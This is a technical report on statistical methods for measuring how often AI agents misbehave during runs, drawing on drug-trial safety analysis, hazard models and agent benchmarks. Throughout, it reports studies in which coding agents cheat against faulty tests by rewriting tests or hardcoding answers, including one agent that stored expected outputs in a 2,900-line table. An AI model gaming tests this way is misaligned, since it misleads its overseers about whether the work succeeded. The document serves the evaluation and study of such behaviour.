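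Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks on the same principle and ran each model 120 times. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120, and Kimi K3 in 83. The agents could always stop without cheating by leaving the faulty test failing and explaining the conflict in their final report. The Claude models did this in 238 of 240 runs.

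The other models used the exit once the instructions explicitly allowed it. Ozer and Nti added a passage saying that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. No model cheated in the 280 runs with this passage, and agents reported the conflict in 279 of them. In the matching runs without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

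The result for GPT-5 is harder to interpret because Zhong and colleagues added the exit and an instruction to use it at the same time. The instruction alone might have lowered the cheating hazard. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench version. The exit lowered the rate on those SWE-bench tasks to 9%, much further than wording alone did, so GPT-5 probably did flag many of them.

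Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems that they could solve but whose automatic checkers were faulty. Gomez separately tested an exit (a tool for reporting the fault) and an instruction (a written policy against rewriting tests or hardcoding answers).

| Condition | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
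| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The tool and the policy each reduced cheating on their own, and the policy reduced it more. But Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with either one alone than at baseline, although each rate came from only 45 runs.

Agents in Gomez's experiment could report a fault and still submit a solution, so reporting was not strictly a competing event. With both measures in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a fault in 53% of its runs. Those runs lasted longer than its others, and its success rate did not change significantly. An evaluator who treated each report as the end of the run would discard the exposure that followed it.

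### The next step and the whole run

The cheating hazard in these calculations is a **cause-specific hazard**, so a run leaves the denominator when the agent flags the task. Someone supervising a live run can use it to judge how risky the next turn is, while someone deciding whether to start a run needs the cumulative incidence, which is the probability that the agent will cheat during the run. If GPT-5's cheating hazard did not change, the option to flag the task cut that probability by five-sixths without changing the risk at each turn of a live run.

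An evaluator can confuse the two by keeping flagged runs in the denominator. Young and colleagues describe the result, the **subdistribution hazard**, as the probability of the event among everyone who has not yet had it, including those who no longer can. In the scenario with an unchanged cheating hazard, 39 of 100 runs are still going at the sixth turn, and about 0.6 runs cheat on that turn. The cause-specific hazard is 0.6/39, or 1.5%. The subdistribution hazard is 0.6/94.5, or 0.6%, because the denominator includes about 55 runs that ended when the agent flagged the task. Statisticians can calculate cumulative incidence from the subdistribution hazard, but it doesn't measure how likely an active agent is to cheat.

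A model can become less likely to cheat at each turn and still cheat in more runs. Suppose a developer updates a model that has a 1.5% chance of cheating and a 15.6% chance of flagging the task at each turn, as in that scenario. Training lowers the per-turn chance of cheating by 40%, but it also makes the model more persistent, so it is only a tenth as likely to flag the task at each turn. The updated model cheats in 27% of runs within 50 turns, compared with 9% before the update, because far fewer runs end in a flag.

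GPT-5 had a higher cheating rate than o3 without the option to stop (54% compared with 49%) and a lower rate with it (9% compared with 12%). With 349 tasks, both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so the ranking may not really have reversed. Still, an evaluator who tested the models only without the option would have no basis for predicting which would cheat more with it.

The ratio between the hazards, such as nine flags for every instance of cheating, gives the final split only if runs can continue indefinitely. In Bouke's ten-attempt example, completion and escape (an action outside the permitted scope) are equally likely at each attempt, so the probability of escape is half the probability that the run ends within the budget:

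hazards of 0.01 each: (0.01/0.02) × (1 − 0.98^10) = 9.1%

hazards of 0.10 each: (0.10/0.20) × (1 − 0.80^10) = 44.6%

(Bouke gives the first figure as 9.2%.) After ten attempts, 82% of the slower runs are still going, compared with 11% of the faster ones. With no limit on attempts, half the runs would end in escape in both cases. An evaluator therefore has to report the budget and either both hazards or the cumulative incidence of each ending.

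### Total and direct effects

Young and colleagues turn this distinction into two definitions of a causal effect. Let Y_K equal 1 if a run contains cheating by step K, and 0 otherwise. The **total effect** of replacing an old model with a new one is

Pr(Y_K = 1 with the new model) − Pr(Y_K = 1 with the old model)

This includes any effect that the new model has by stopping more or less often. The **controlled direct effect** compares the models in a situation where no run can stop:

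Pr(Y_K = 1 with the new model and no stopping) − Pr(Y_K = 1 with the old model and no stopping)

The invented update makes a deployment with a working exit more dangerous, raising the cheating rate from 9% to 27%, a total effect of 18 percentage points. It would make a deployment without an exit safer. If neither version could flag a task and the cheating hazards stayed the same, the old version would cheat in 54% of runs within 50 turns and the new one in 37%, so the direct effect is a decrease of 17 points.

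The fall from 54% to 9% is the total effect of giving GPT-5 an exit and an instruction to use it. The direct effect would be zero if the cheating hazard did not change, and a decrease of 45 points if GPT-5 never used the exit.

Young and colleagues estimated both kinds of effect using existing data from the trial of estrogen for prostate cancer. Over five years, treated patients had about 0.77 times the placebo group's risk of dying of prostate cancer, but about 1.2 times its risk of dying of something else. With other deaths hypothetically removed, the risk ratio for death from prostate cancer was 0.91 or 0.98, depending on the method. Most of the apparent protection may therefore have come from patients dying of other causes first. All of these estimates had wide intervals that included a ratio of 1, meaning no effect.

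Combining the event of interest and the competing event into a single outcome avoids the choice between the effects. In the trial, that outcome was death from any cause, and treatment made little difference to it. Combining the events makes less sense for agents, because a run that ends with the agent cheating would count the same as one that ends with it honestly flagging the task. The invented update would lower the share of runs with the combined outcome from nearly 100% to 72%, while tripling the share with cheating.

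The two effects also require different evidence. An evaluator can estimate the total effect by giving both models the same tasks and recording how every run turns out. To estimate the direct effect from runs in which agents were free to stop, the evaluator must make the same assumptions as when correcting for runs that a monitor halted, including that enough similar runs continued. If GPT-5 flagged tasks at the rate in the table, only about 8 of 349 runs would still be going after 20 turns and almost none after 50. The evaluator could then learn little about late cheating, however they weighted the runs.

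### What would have happened if no run had stopped?

The hypothetical question matters because some deployments give agents no working way to stop. For example, no human may be on duty at night, or the software may return every unfinished task to the agent. A low cheating rate that depends entirely on agents being able to stop would falsely reassure the operator of such a deployment. Developers can also use the direct effect to determine whether a training change made the model less prone to cheat or only quicker to stop.

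The question is also easier to answer for agents than for patients. Young and colleagues object that the estimate can't be checked, because nobody can run a trial in which death from other causes is impossible. But an evaluator can remove an agent's exit, as Zhong and colleagues did in their main experiment. An evaluator who saves each run's state can also return to the point where the agent flagged the task, refuse the request and let a copy continue in a sandbox.

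But an evaluator could prevent an agent from stopping by leaving out the option, ignoring the flag, or replying that the agent must keep working, and these methods may produce different cheating rates. Ozer and Nti's results suggest that the reply would matter. In an exploratory analysis of only the three models that cheated in their main study, cheating rose from 68% to 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, but a threat of shutdown made no difference. An evaluator who reports a cheating rate "without stopping" should say exactly how they prevented the agents from stopping, including the wording of any reply.

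Agents that flag a task may also differ from those that continue. In Gomez's experiment, agents did not cheat in 98.7% of the runs in which they reported a fault. If agents that stop after flagging a task are similarly unlikely to cheat, the usual calculation would overstate the risk, because it assumes that, had they continued, they would have cheated as often as the others. However, Gomez's agents had a channel that accepted their reports, and agents whose reports were refused might behave worse.

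One could also object on principle that it seems perverse to judge a model by what it would do if it couldn't flag an impossible task, since flagging is what the developer wants. This objection is convincing for an operator who will keep the exit working and should choose between models by their total effect. It is less convincing if the exit may fail, in which case the operator should test the models without an exit instead of extrapolating from runs that had one.

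Young and colleagues mention comparing treatments only among people who would not have the competing event under either one, which doesn't require preventing stopping. In medicine nobody can identify these people, because each patient receives only one treatment. An evaluator can come closer by running both models many times on every task and keeping the tasks that neither model ever flags. But these may be the tasks whose contradictions are hardest to notice, so the result might not apply to the rest.

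## Seventeen drug trials analyzed with rival estimators

Correcting for exposure and early endings is worthwhile only if simpler measures often give different results. Drug safety analysts have tested whether they do, using data from real trials, where patients also leave early or die. Nine drug companies and an academic trial center supplied data from 17 randomized trials to a project called SAVVY, and statisticians used each of the usual estimators to calculate the risks of 186 types of side effect.

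*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2021) describes the results for patients who received the experimental treatment. The 17 trials each had between 200 and 7,171 patients, and 12 of them tested cancer treatments. Each sponsor ran shared code on its own data and passed on only summary results.

Nobody knows the true risks in real trials, so the statisticians compared each estimator with the Aalen–Johansen estimate, which allows for both censoring and competing events without assuming a constant hazard. They defined competing events broadly, as death or anything else in the course of the disease or treatment that stopped the recording of side effects, such as a patient coming off the drug. On average, about half the patients had a competing event first, just under a third were censored, and the rest had the side effect.

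### Errors in a single group

Regulators label side effects by frequency, for example "common" (1% to 10%) or "very common" (10% or more). The last column gives the number of side effects whose label differed from the one based on the Aalen–Johansen estimate.

| Estimator | Average ratio to Aalen–Johansen | Labels changed (of 186) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the side effect | 0.97 | 2 |
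| Probability from the rate, with competing events | 1.13 | 10 |
| Aalen–Johansen with only deaths as competing events | 1.17 | 14 |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier | 1.21 | 16 |
| Probability from the rate, ignoring competing events | 2.10 | 38 |

The plain share, which medical papers call the incidence proportion, was only 3% too low on average. It handles competing events correctly, so its error comes from censoring. Stegherr and colleagues think the error was small because side effects and competing events often happened early in these trials, while most censoring came much later. But they found that the amount of censoring poorly predicted how large the error was, because the timing of censoring mattered too.

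Some errors were also much larger than the average. In one trial, 44 of 752 patients (5.9%) had a particular side effect, but observation ended for 63% of the patients before they had either the side effect or a competing event. The Aalen–Johansen estimate was 10.9%, nearly twice the observed share.

In the worst case, only three of 274 patients had the side effect, a share of 1.1%, while the Aalen–Johansen estimate was 3.7% and one minus Kaplan–Meier was 20.8%. These figures would fit two side effects that came early and a third that came when only about five patients were still under observation. Kaplan–Meier then treats that one event as a risk of one in five. Aalen–Johansen multiplies the one in five by the roughly 15% chance of lasting that long, which adds three percentage points. One patient would therefore account for most of the gap. The 95% interval for the ratio of the share to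 the Aalen–Johansen estimate runs from 0.08 to just over 1, so the share may not have been wrong. Evaluators should likewise be wary of an Aalen–Johansen curve that jumps when only a handful of runs are left.

One minus Kaplan–Meier gave estimates that were too high because it ignores competing events. Its ratio to the reference rose by about 4% for every additional ten percentage points of patients with competing events. More censoring made the overestimate smaller because fewer competing events were observed.

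The exposure-adjusted rate has to be converted before it can be compared with a probability. The simplest conversion is 1 − e^(−rate × time), which ignores competing events. For the invented model A, it gives 63%, as Kaplan–Meier does, instead of the correct 10%. In the real trials it did much worse than Kaplan–Meier, probably because many side effects came early, when most patients were under observation. The rate then mostly reflects that early period, and the formula applies that rate to several years.

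Adding a separate rate for competing events cut the average overestimate from 110% to 13%. Stegherr and colleagues conclude that ignoring competing events caused more error than assuming constant hazards. The remaining error grew with the amount of censoring.

Even the Aalen–Johansen method overestimated the risk by 17% when the statisticians counted only deaths as competing events and treated every other ending as censoring. An evaluator would make the same mistake by counting completed tasks as competing events but treating refusals and crashes caused by the agent as censoring.

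These averages may not hold for other data. The sponsors chose which trials to contribute, most were in cancer, and all were complete. Stegherr and colleagues warn that the estimators may behave differently in an interim safety analysis, when the proportion of censored patients may differ. An evaluator who checks the results while many runs are unfinished faces the same problem.

### Comparisons between groups

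If an estimator is wrong in the same direction for both groups, its errors might cancel in a comparison. In a companion paper with the same main title, Rufibach, Stegherr and colleagues (2020) tested this by comparing relative risks (the treatment group's risk divided by the control group's).

When the treatment and control groups were compared, the errors in the plain share cancelled out on average. The errors in one minus Kaplan–Meier did not, because it overestimated the risk by 19% in the treatment groups and 32% in the control groups. Control patients had more competing events, so ignoring those events inflated their estimated risk more. One minus Kaplan–Meier therefore made the experimental treatments look safer relative to the controls than they were.

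The researchers also sorted each comparison into one of four categories adapted from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of new drugs. A comparison is classed as "no effect" if the 95% interval for the relative risk includes 1, and as "major" if the whole interval lies below 0.75 or above 1.33. "Minor" and "considerable" effects fall in between.

| Estimator | Average ratio of its relative risk to Aalen–Johansen's | Comparisons in a different category |
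|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the side effect | 1.00 | 17 of 156 |
| Probability from the rate, with competing events | 0.98 | 21 of 156 |
| Aalen–Johansen with only deaths as competing events | 0.86 | 34 of 156 |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier | 0.84 | 40 of 155 |
| Probability from the rate, ignoring competing events | 0.73 | 57 of 156 |

Even the best alternative changed the category in 11% of comparisons, and the worst changed it in more than a third. Of the 34 effects classed as major with Aalen–Johansen, eight fell in the "no effect" category with one minus Kaplan–Meier. Some of the changes are smaller than they sound, because a tiny shift can move an interval near a cutoff into another category.

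The categories don't distinguish benefits from harms, so we can't tell from these counts how often changing the estimator reversed the direction of an effect. Effect sizes did change a lot in individual cases. In a later summary of the project, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) report that the share overestimated the relative risk by up to a factor of three and one minus Kaplan–Meier underestimated it by up to a factor of four.

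The 2020 paper also compared ratios of exposure-adjusted rates with hazard ratios from Cox regression. Cox regression, a standard method, compares the two groups' hazards at the same time since the start of treatment. It assumes the ratio between the hazards is constant, but lets the hazards themselves rise and fall. The rate ratios were about 20% lower on average than the hazard ratios, and 19 of 94 comparisons changed category.

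For 30 of the same 94 comparisons, the Cox hazard ratio and the Aalen–Johansen relative risk led to different categories. Rufibach and colleagues do not regard this as an error in either method, because a hazard and a probability are different quantities. The experimental treatments generally lowered the hazard of competing events, so patients were at risk of side effects for longer. The invented models A and B differ in the same way.

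In their 2024 summary, Rufibach and colleagues reviewed six guidelines on reporting drug safety and found that none mentioned competing events, although several recommended Kaplan–Meier-type methods.

### Fixing the question before the analysis

Some of the disagreement between estimators disappears once analysts say exactly what they want to know. For drug trials, the main guidance on how to specify this is ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called ICH E9(R1). ICH is an international council that sets common standards for drug regulators and companies.

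The addendum asks trial planners to list the **intercurrent events**, which are events after treatment starts that change what later measurements mean or make them impossible. Examples are stopping the drug, switching to another one and dying. Planners choose a strategy for handling each event before they design the trial. The scheduled end of a study is not an intercurrent event, because it only leaves some data missing.

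To see what the strategies mean for agents, suppose a company gives a model 100 jobs. In 40 of them, the model crashes on its first step, before doing anything, and a backup model takes over. The backup commits a harmful action in 6 of those jobs. The original model commits a harmful action in 8 of the other 60.

| Strategy | Question about the jobs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How often does a job involve harm, whichever model finishes it? | 14% |
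| While on treatment | How often does the original model do harm before it finishes or crashes? | 8% |
| Hypothetical | How often would the original model do harm if it never crashed? | 13%, if crashes strike at random |
| Composite | How often does a job involve a crash or harm by the original model? | 48% |

The **treatment policy** strategy uses the outcome regardless of the interruption. It suits a company that will deploy the model together with its backup, because the company is buying the combination. ICH notes that this strategy generally can't handle terminal events, since a dead patient has no later measurements. Likewise, without a backup, there would be no actions to count after a crash.

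The **while on treatment** strategy uses only what happens before the interruption. *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* also calls it "at-risk", which is a better name for agents. The while-alive rates for the simulated towns use this strategy. ICH advises particular care when interruptions differ between the groups, and says analysts should usually also report how long patients went before the interruption. So an evaluator who reports 8% should also show when and how often the model crashed.

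Under the **hypothetical** strategy, analysts estimate what would have happened without the interruption. ICH requires a clear description of the imagined scenario and is skeptical of some scenarios. For example, it doubts that regulators should care what would have happened if patients who stopped a drug because of a bad reaction had kept taking it, because being unable to tolerate a drug can itself be a bad outcome. The same objection applies to an agent that crashes because it fills up the computer's memory, since assuming the crash didn't happen would leave out part of the agent's own behavior.

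The **composite** strategy counts the interruption itself as a bad outcome. This makes sense for a crash that ruins the job, but not for an honest flag. A fifth strategy compares treatments only among patients who would (or would not) have the intercurrent event, which is like comparing two models only on tasks that neither would flag.

A single study can combine strategies. *Randomized clinical trial to compare efficacy and safety of repeated courses*, a trial protocol for children with a kidney disease, uses a composite strategy for death, counting it along with relapse as a bad outcome. It uses a treatment policy strategy for departures from the assigned treatment, which it ignores. For children who drop out without getting worse, it uses a hypothetical strategy and assumes they would have fared like those who stayed. An evaluator could similarly count a crash that corrupts data as a failure,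 ignore an automatic restart, and treat a power cut as if it had never happened.

The 2024 SAVVY summary points out that the addendum never discusses competing events, so it is unclear which of its strategies, if any, applies to them. In December 2025, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, members of an industry working group, asked ICH to clarify this. They report that project teams and regulators hold strong and often opposing views. An evaluator would therefore do better to write out the question in a full sentence, as in the table, than to rely on the name of a strategy.

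### The case for exposure-adjusted rates

SAVVY's worst result came from converting a rate into a probability, which evaluators need not do. A company that keeps agents running all day needs the rate itself. Calculating the rate takes only two totals, so a reader can often do it from published results even when nobody has released the logs.

The usual objection is that a rate assumes a constant hazard. Nabi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Average Cause-Specific Hazard*, show that it often doesn't need to. They define an average hazard over a fixed period, which for agents with a budget of K steps is

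average hazard = F(K) / R(K)

Here F(K) is the cumulative incidence of a first harmful action by step K, and R(K) is the average number of steps, up to K, before a run has its first harmful action or ends in another way. The definition gives 0.01 for model A and 0.005 for model B, as before. It requires no assumption about the shape of the hazard.

If every run continues until it ends on its own or reaches the same budget, the ordinary rate of first events estimates exactly this quantity. It also does so when runs are cut off at different points, provided the hazard is constant. But in simulations with a rising hazard and varying cutoffs, the ordinary rate was about 4% too low. With 1,000 patients, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 90% of the time.

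Nabi and colleagues fix this by estimating F(K) with the Aalen–Johansen method and R(K) with the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve for any ending. They recommend reporting the average hazard together with the cumulative incidence. This strongly supports using rates when an evaluator gives every run the same budget, because the rate can then be interpreted without assuming a constant hazard.

But a rate with a clear meaning can still give an unfair comparison. Suppose two models have identical hazards, 2% at each of the first ten steps and 0.2% at every later step. One model always finishes by step 10, and the other keeps going to the shared limit of 100. The first model's rate is 2 harmful actions per 100 steps and the second's is 0.42. The first looks almost five times as dangerous, but the second's rate is lower only because it includes the safer steps after step 10.

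Bender and Beckmann (2019), in *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio*, describe a real case from a trial of the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide. Side-effect monitoring lasted a median of 17.1 months for patients on the drug and 5.4 months for those on placebo. They compare three analyses of hot flashes, all of which counted only each patient's first:

| Measure | Enzalutamide | Placebo | Ratio (95% interval) |
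|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 20.0% | 7.9% | 2.52 (1.93–3.28) |
| First events per 100 patient-years | 14.7 | 12.4 | 1.19 (0.87–1.63) |
| Hazard, by Cox regression | – | – | 2.29 (1.73–3.05) |

Cox regression, which compares patients at the same point in treatment, put the hazard of hot flashes more than twice as high in the enzalutamide group. Dividing by exposure reduced the ratio to 1.19, which was no longer statistically significant, because the hazard fell over time and the group's longer follow-up added many months with few hot flashes to its denominator. That lower ratio seemed to support an argument the drug's maker could reasonably make, that longer follow-up might explain the difference in shares. Bender and Beckmann caution that the censoring may have depended on the outcome, but they still consider the Cox result interpretable.

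They also simulated 7,308 combinations of hazard shape, follow-up, risk, effect and sample size to find out when a rate ratio is a safe substitute for a hazard ratio. Their rule of thumb depends on how long the control group's follow-up is relative to the treatment group's, and on the risk in the control group:

| Control group's relative follow-up | Highest risk at which the rate ratio is acceptable |
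|---|---|
| Equal | 25% |
| 90% to 100% | 10% |
| 50% to 90% | 1% |
| Below 50% | Never |

The rule applies when nobody knows how the hazard changes over time. In Emergence AI's simulated towns, the Grok agents had at most 27% of the Gemini agents' exposure. The rule covers only first events, and the towns had repeated crimes, but such a large gap in exposure is a good reason to distrust the near-tie between the Grok and Gemini crime rates.

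An evaluator with step-by-step logs can avoid most of this problem by dividing runs into intervals, such as steps 1–10 and 11–100, and comparing the models' rates within each. In the invented example, both models would have a rate of 2 per 100 steps in the first interval, and only one model would have runs in the second. Selection can still distort the comparison at later steps.

A single overall rate is useful to an operator whose runs will be about as long as those in the test. But it doesn't reliably show which model is more likely to misbehave at a given step, unless the hazards are constant or both models' runs last about equally long.

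### Where agents differ from patients

Drug trials have censoring because patients join at different times and may drop out. An evaluator can prevent most censoring by giving every agent run the same budget, which makes the simple share of runs with misbehavior as good as the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Competing events remain, because agents can still finish or crash before they misbehave.

When faulty test equipment cuts a run short, the evaluator can repeat the run. This is valid only if the fault had nothing to do with the agent. If the equipment crashes more often in risky runs, repeating every crashed run until one finishes would replace risky runs with less risky ones, and the model would look safer than it is.

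Evaluators can also answer hypothetical questions by changing the conditions and testing again, for example after removing an agent's exit or repairing whatever caused the crashes. Running each task many times also shows how much the risk varies between tasks. In a drug trial, the corresponding variation between patients is hard to separate from chance, because each patient can have a first side effect only once.

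Agents are harder to analyze in other ways. SAVVY counted only the first side effect of each type, so each patient contributed at most one event to a calculation. An agent can take thousands of actions in a run, and one harmful action often leads to others, as in the simulated towns.

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much this reduces the information in the data. If every run has m actions, and ρ is the correlation between any two actions in the same run, then

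effective number of actions = total actions / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A set of 100 runs with 1,000 actions each contains 100,000 actions. A correlation of 0.01 between actions within a run reduces the effective number to about 9,100, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to about 990. If the actions in a run were perfectly correlated, the effective number would be 100, one per run. At a correlation of 0.1, an interval that treats all 100,000 actions as independent would be about ten times too narrow.

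A trial with 7,171 patients samples that many different people, while an evaluator who runs 20 tasks 500 times each samples only 20 different tasks. The extra runs make the estimates for those tasks more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would behave on other tasks.

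## The dispute over whether agents fail at a constant rate

An exposure-adjusted rate measured in one test applies to runs of any length only if the hazard is constant. A short test gives a rate that is too low for longer runs if the hazard rises during a run, and too high if it falls.

The main debate about the shape of the hazard for AI agents concerns task failure rather than misbehavior. An agent can fail a coding task just by writing a bug. But the same mathematics applies to failure and misbehavior, and the debate shows that ordinary benchmark results reveal little about when things go wrong.

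### The half-life proposal and its revision

The data come from METR, a research organization that tests AI models on tasks and measures each task's length by the time a human needs, not by the time or number of steps the agent takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's 2025 paper, this was 59 minutes, while the model succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks.

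Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each model has a constant chance of failing per minute of human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If T is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its probability of success. Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. A constant rate would also make an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

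Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard formula. Humans succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.4%. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours, so the mismatch is much larger than Ord thought.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

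S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before success becomes unlikely, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 and falls if k < 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans.

This persuaded Ord. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazards fall as a task continues. The two curves make very different predictions away from the middle, as these figures for a model with a one-hour horizon show:

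| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 2-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

The data don't show which curve is right at the extremes. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven language models better and METR's log-logistic curve fitted seven others better. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is only a twentieth of that under the log-logistic curve. Most safety questions concern rare events, where the choice of curve matters most.

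### Unequal tasks can imitate a falling hazard

All these curves combine results from many tasks, and some tasks are harder per minute than others. The pooled hazard can therefore fall even if each task's hazard is constant. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, half on hard tasks, where it has a 20% chance of failing at every step, and half on easy tasks, where the chance is 2%.

| Step | Hard runs still going | Easy runs still going | Pooled hazard |
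|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 205 | 461 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 67 | 417 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 7 | 341 | 2.4% |
| 50 | 0 | 186 | 2.0% |

The pooled hazard falls because the hard runs fail first and leave the easy ones behind, even though the agent never improves during a run. This effect, called frailty, could also make the survivors of the mixed-model town look as if their behavior had improved.

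Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original 2025 paper, and Hamilton acknowledged that task length and difficulty are almost inseparable in METR's data. In November 2026 Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much damage it does to the argument for falling hazards. METR's log-logistic curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/T)^β]

Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly this curve whenever β is 1 or less. More generally, a mixture of tasks that all have Weibull hazards of shape k can produce it if k is at least β. With β = 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the benchmark's success curve would be the same in all three cases. Adding more tasks would make the estimate of the curve more precise but would not help distinguish between these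 cases.

The same problem affects Hamilton's fits. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but unequal difficulty, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for the best models. We would therefore expect an estimate of k below 1 under either explanation.

### What repeated runs add

An evaluator can learn more by running each task at least twice. If tasks differ in difficulty, two runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. In the example above, the agent gets through ten steps in 10.7% of runs on hard tasks and 81.7% on easy ones, or 46% overall. The probability that two runs of the same task both get through is

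(0.107² + 0.817²) / 2 = 34%

If all tasks were equally hard and the hazard fell within each run, the figure would be 0.46², or 21%. The single-run curve would be the same in both cases.

The 34% is also the probability that a single run gets through twenty steps. This is no coincidence, because two ten-step runs of one task carry the same total risk as one twenty-step run if that task's hazard is constant. Zhao generalizes the result to any shape k:

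probability that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If k = 2, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a task as in one attempt at a task 1.4 times as long. The ratio rises to 2.4 if k = 0.8. An evaluator can therefore estimate k from the horizontal distance between the curves for one success and two successes.

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's run-level data and found no clear sign of falling hazards in any of the main analyses, but some evidence of rising hazards for the most capable models. In the older release, the 95% intervals indicated rising hazards for all five of these models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. This restriction matters because runs launched together may fail together for technical reasons, which would look like a difference in task difficulty. In the newer release, most intervals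 for the ten most capable models indicated rising hazards in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts.

These results also depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. METR's one-hour and eight-hour tasks are different tasks, and nobody recorded whether an agent was still on track after the first hour of an eight-hour one. If long tasks are harder from the start, success drops faster with length, and an analyst could mistake this for a hazard that rises during each run. Zhao proves that pass-or-fail results at the end of a task can contradict the prefix assumption only in special cases, for example if longer tasks have higher success rates. Otherwise, some model that satisfies the assumption will fit the data as well as the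 true model does.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption directly with a chain of simple arithmetic in two lengths. The short version was exactly the first half of the long version. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply the previous result by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other.

Zhao ran four preregistered experiments, with the main analyses fixed before the data came in. Each had 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length. The last column shows how much less often the model got all the shared steps right when they were part of the longer task.

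| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Loss on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

None of the 95% intervals included zero. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task stopped there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption therefore failed on this task, in a way that makes hazards seem to rise more steeply than they do. In the replication, at the first sampling setting, Zhao's method gave k = 5.2 from end-of-task results alone and 3.6 from the steps within runs.

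The main cause was the length of the lists. For Qwen3-8B, doubling the lists while still asking for 24 values lowered the score by 11.5 points, although it added just 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt. Longer lists also accounted for about half the loss in gpt-oss-20b. Asking that model for more values seemed to lower its score by a further 11 points, but the wording of the prompt also changed in this comparison, and some of the loss came from runs that gave no usable answer.

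The experiments also showed the hazard rising within runs. If each chain had a constant hazard, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the actual success rate over 48 steps was 50 percentage points lower than that. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed the second half as a new task, the error rate returned to about the level of a short task, so the later steps were not themselves the source of the difficulty.

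The finding matters for matching benchmarks by length, because the first 50 steps of a 500-step task may not carry the same risk as a 50-step task, even if the work looks the same. However, it comes from a model doing arithmetic without tools, which differs greatly from an agent working in a real environment, and a wrong sum is not misconduct.

### Shortcuts in larger programs

There is less evidence on misbehavior itself, and none of it gives the hazard at each step. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see the tests of individual features, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

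Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on programs of every size, but the gap grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points over the benchmark's full range. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. Size predicted the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21.

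Most of this gap is not harmful misbehavior. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that agents more often built features that worked separately but not together. In one database task, an agent passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, with no apparent attempt to cheat. In the clearest exploit, an agent asked to write a compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

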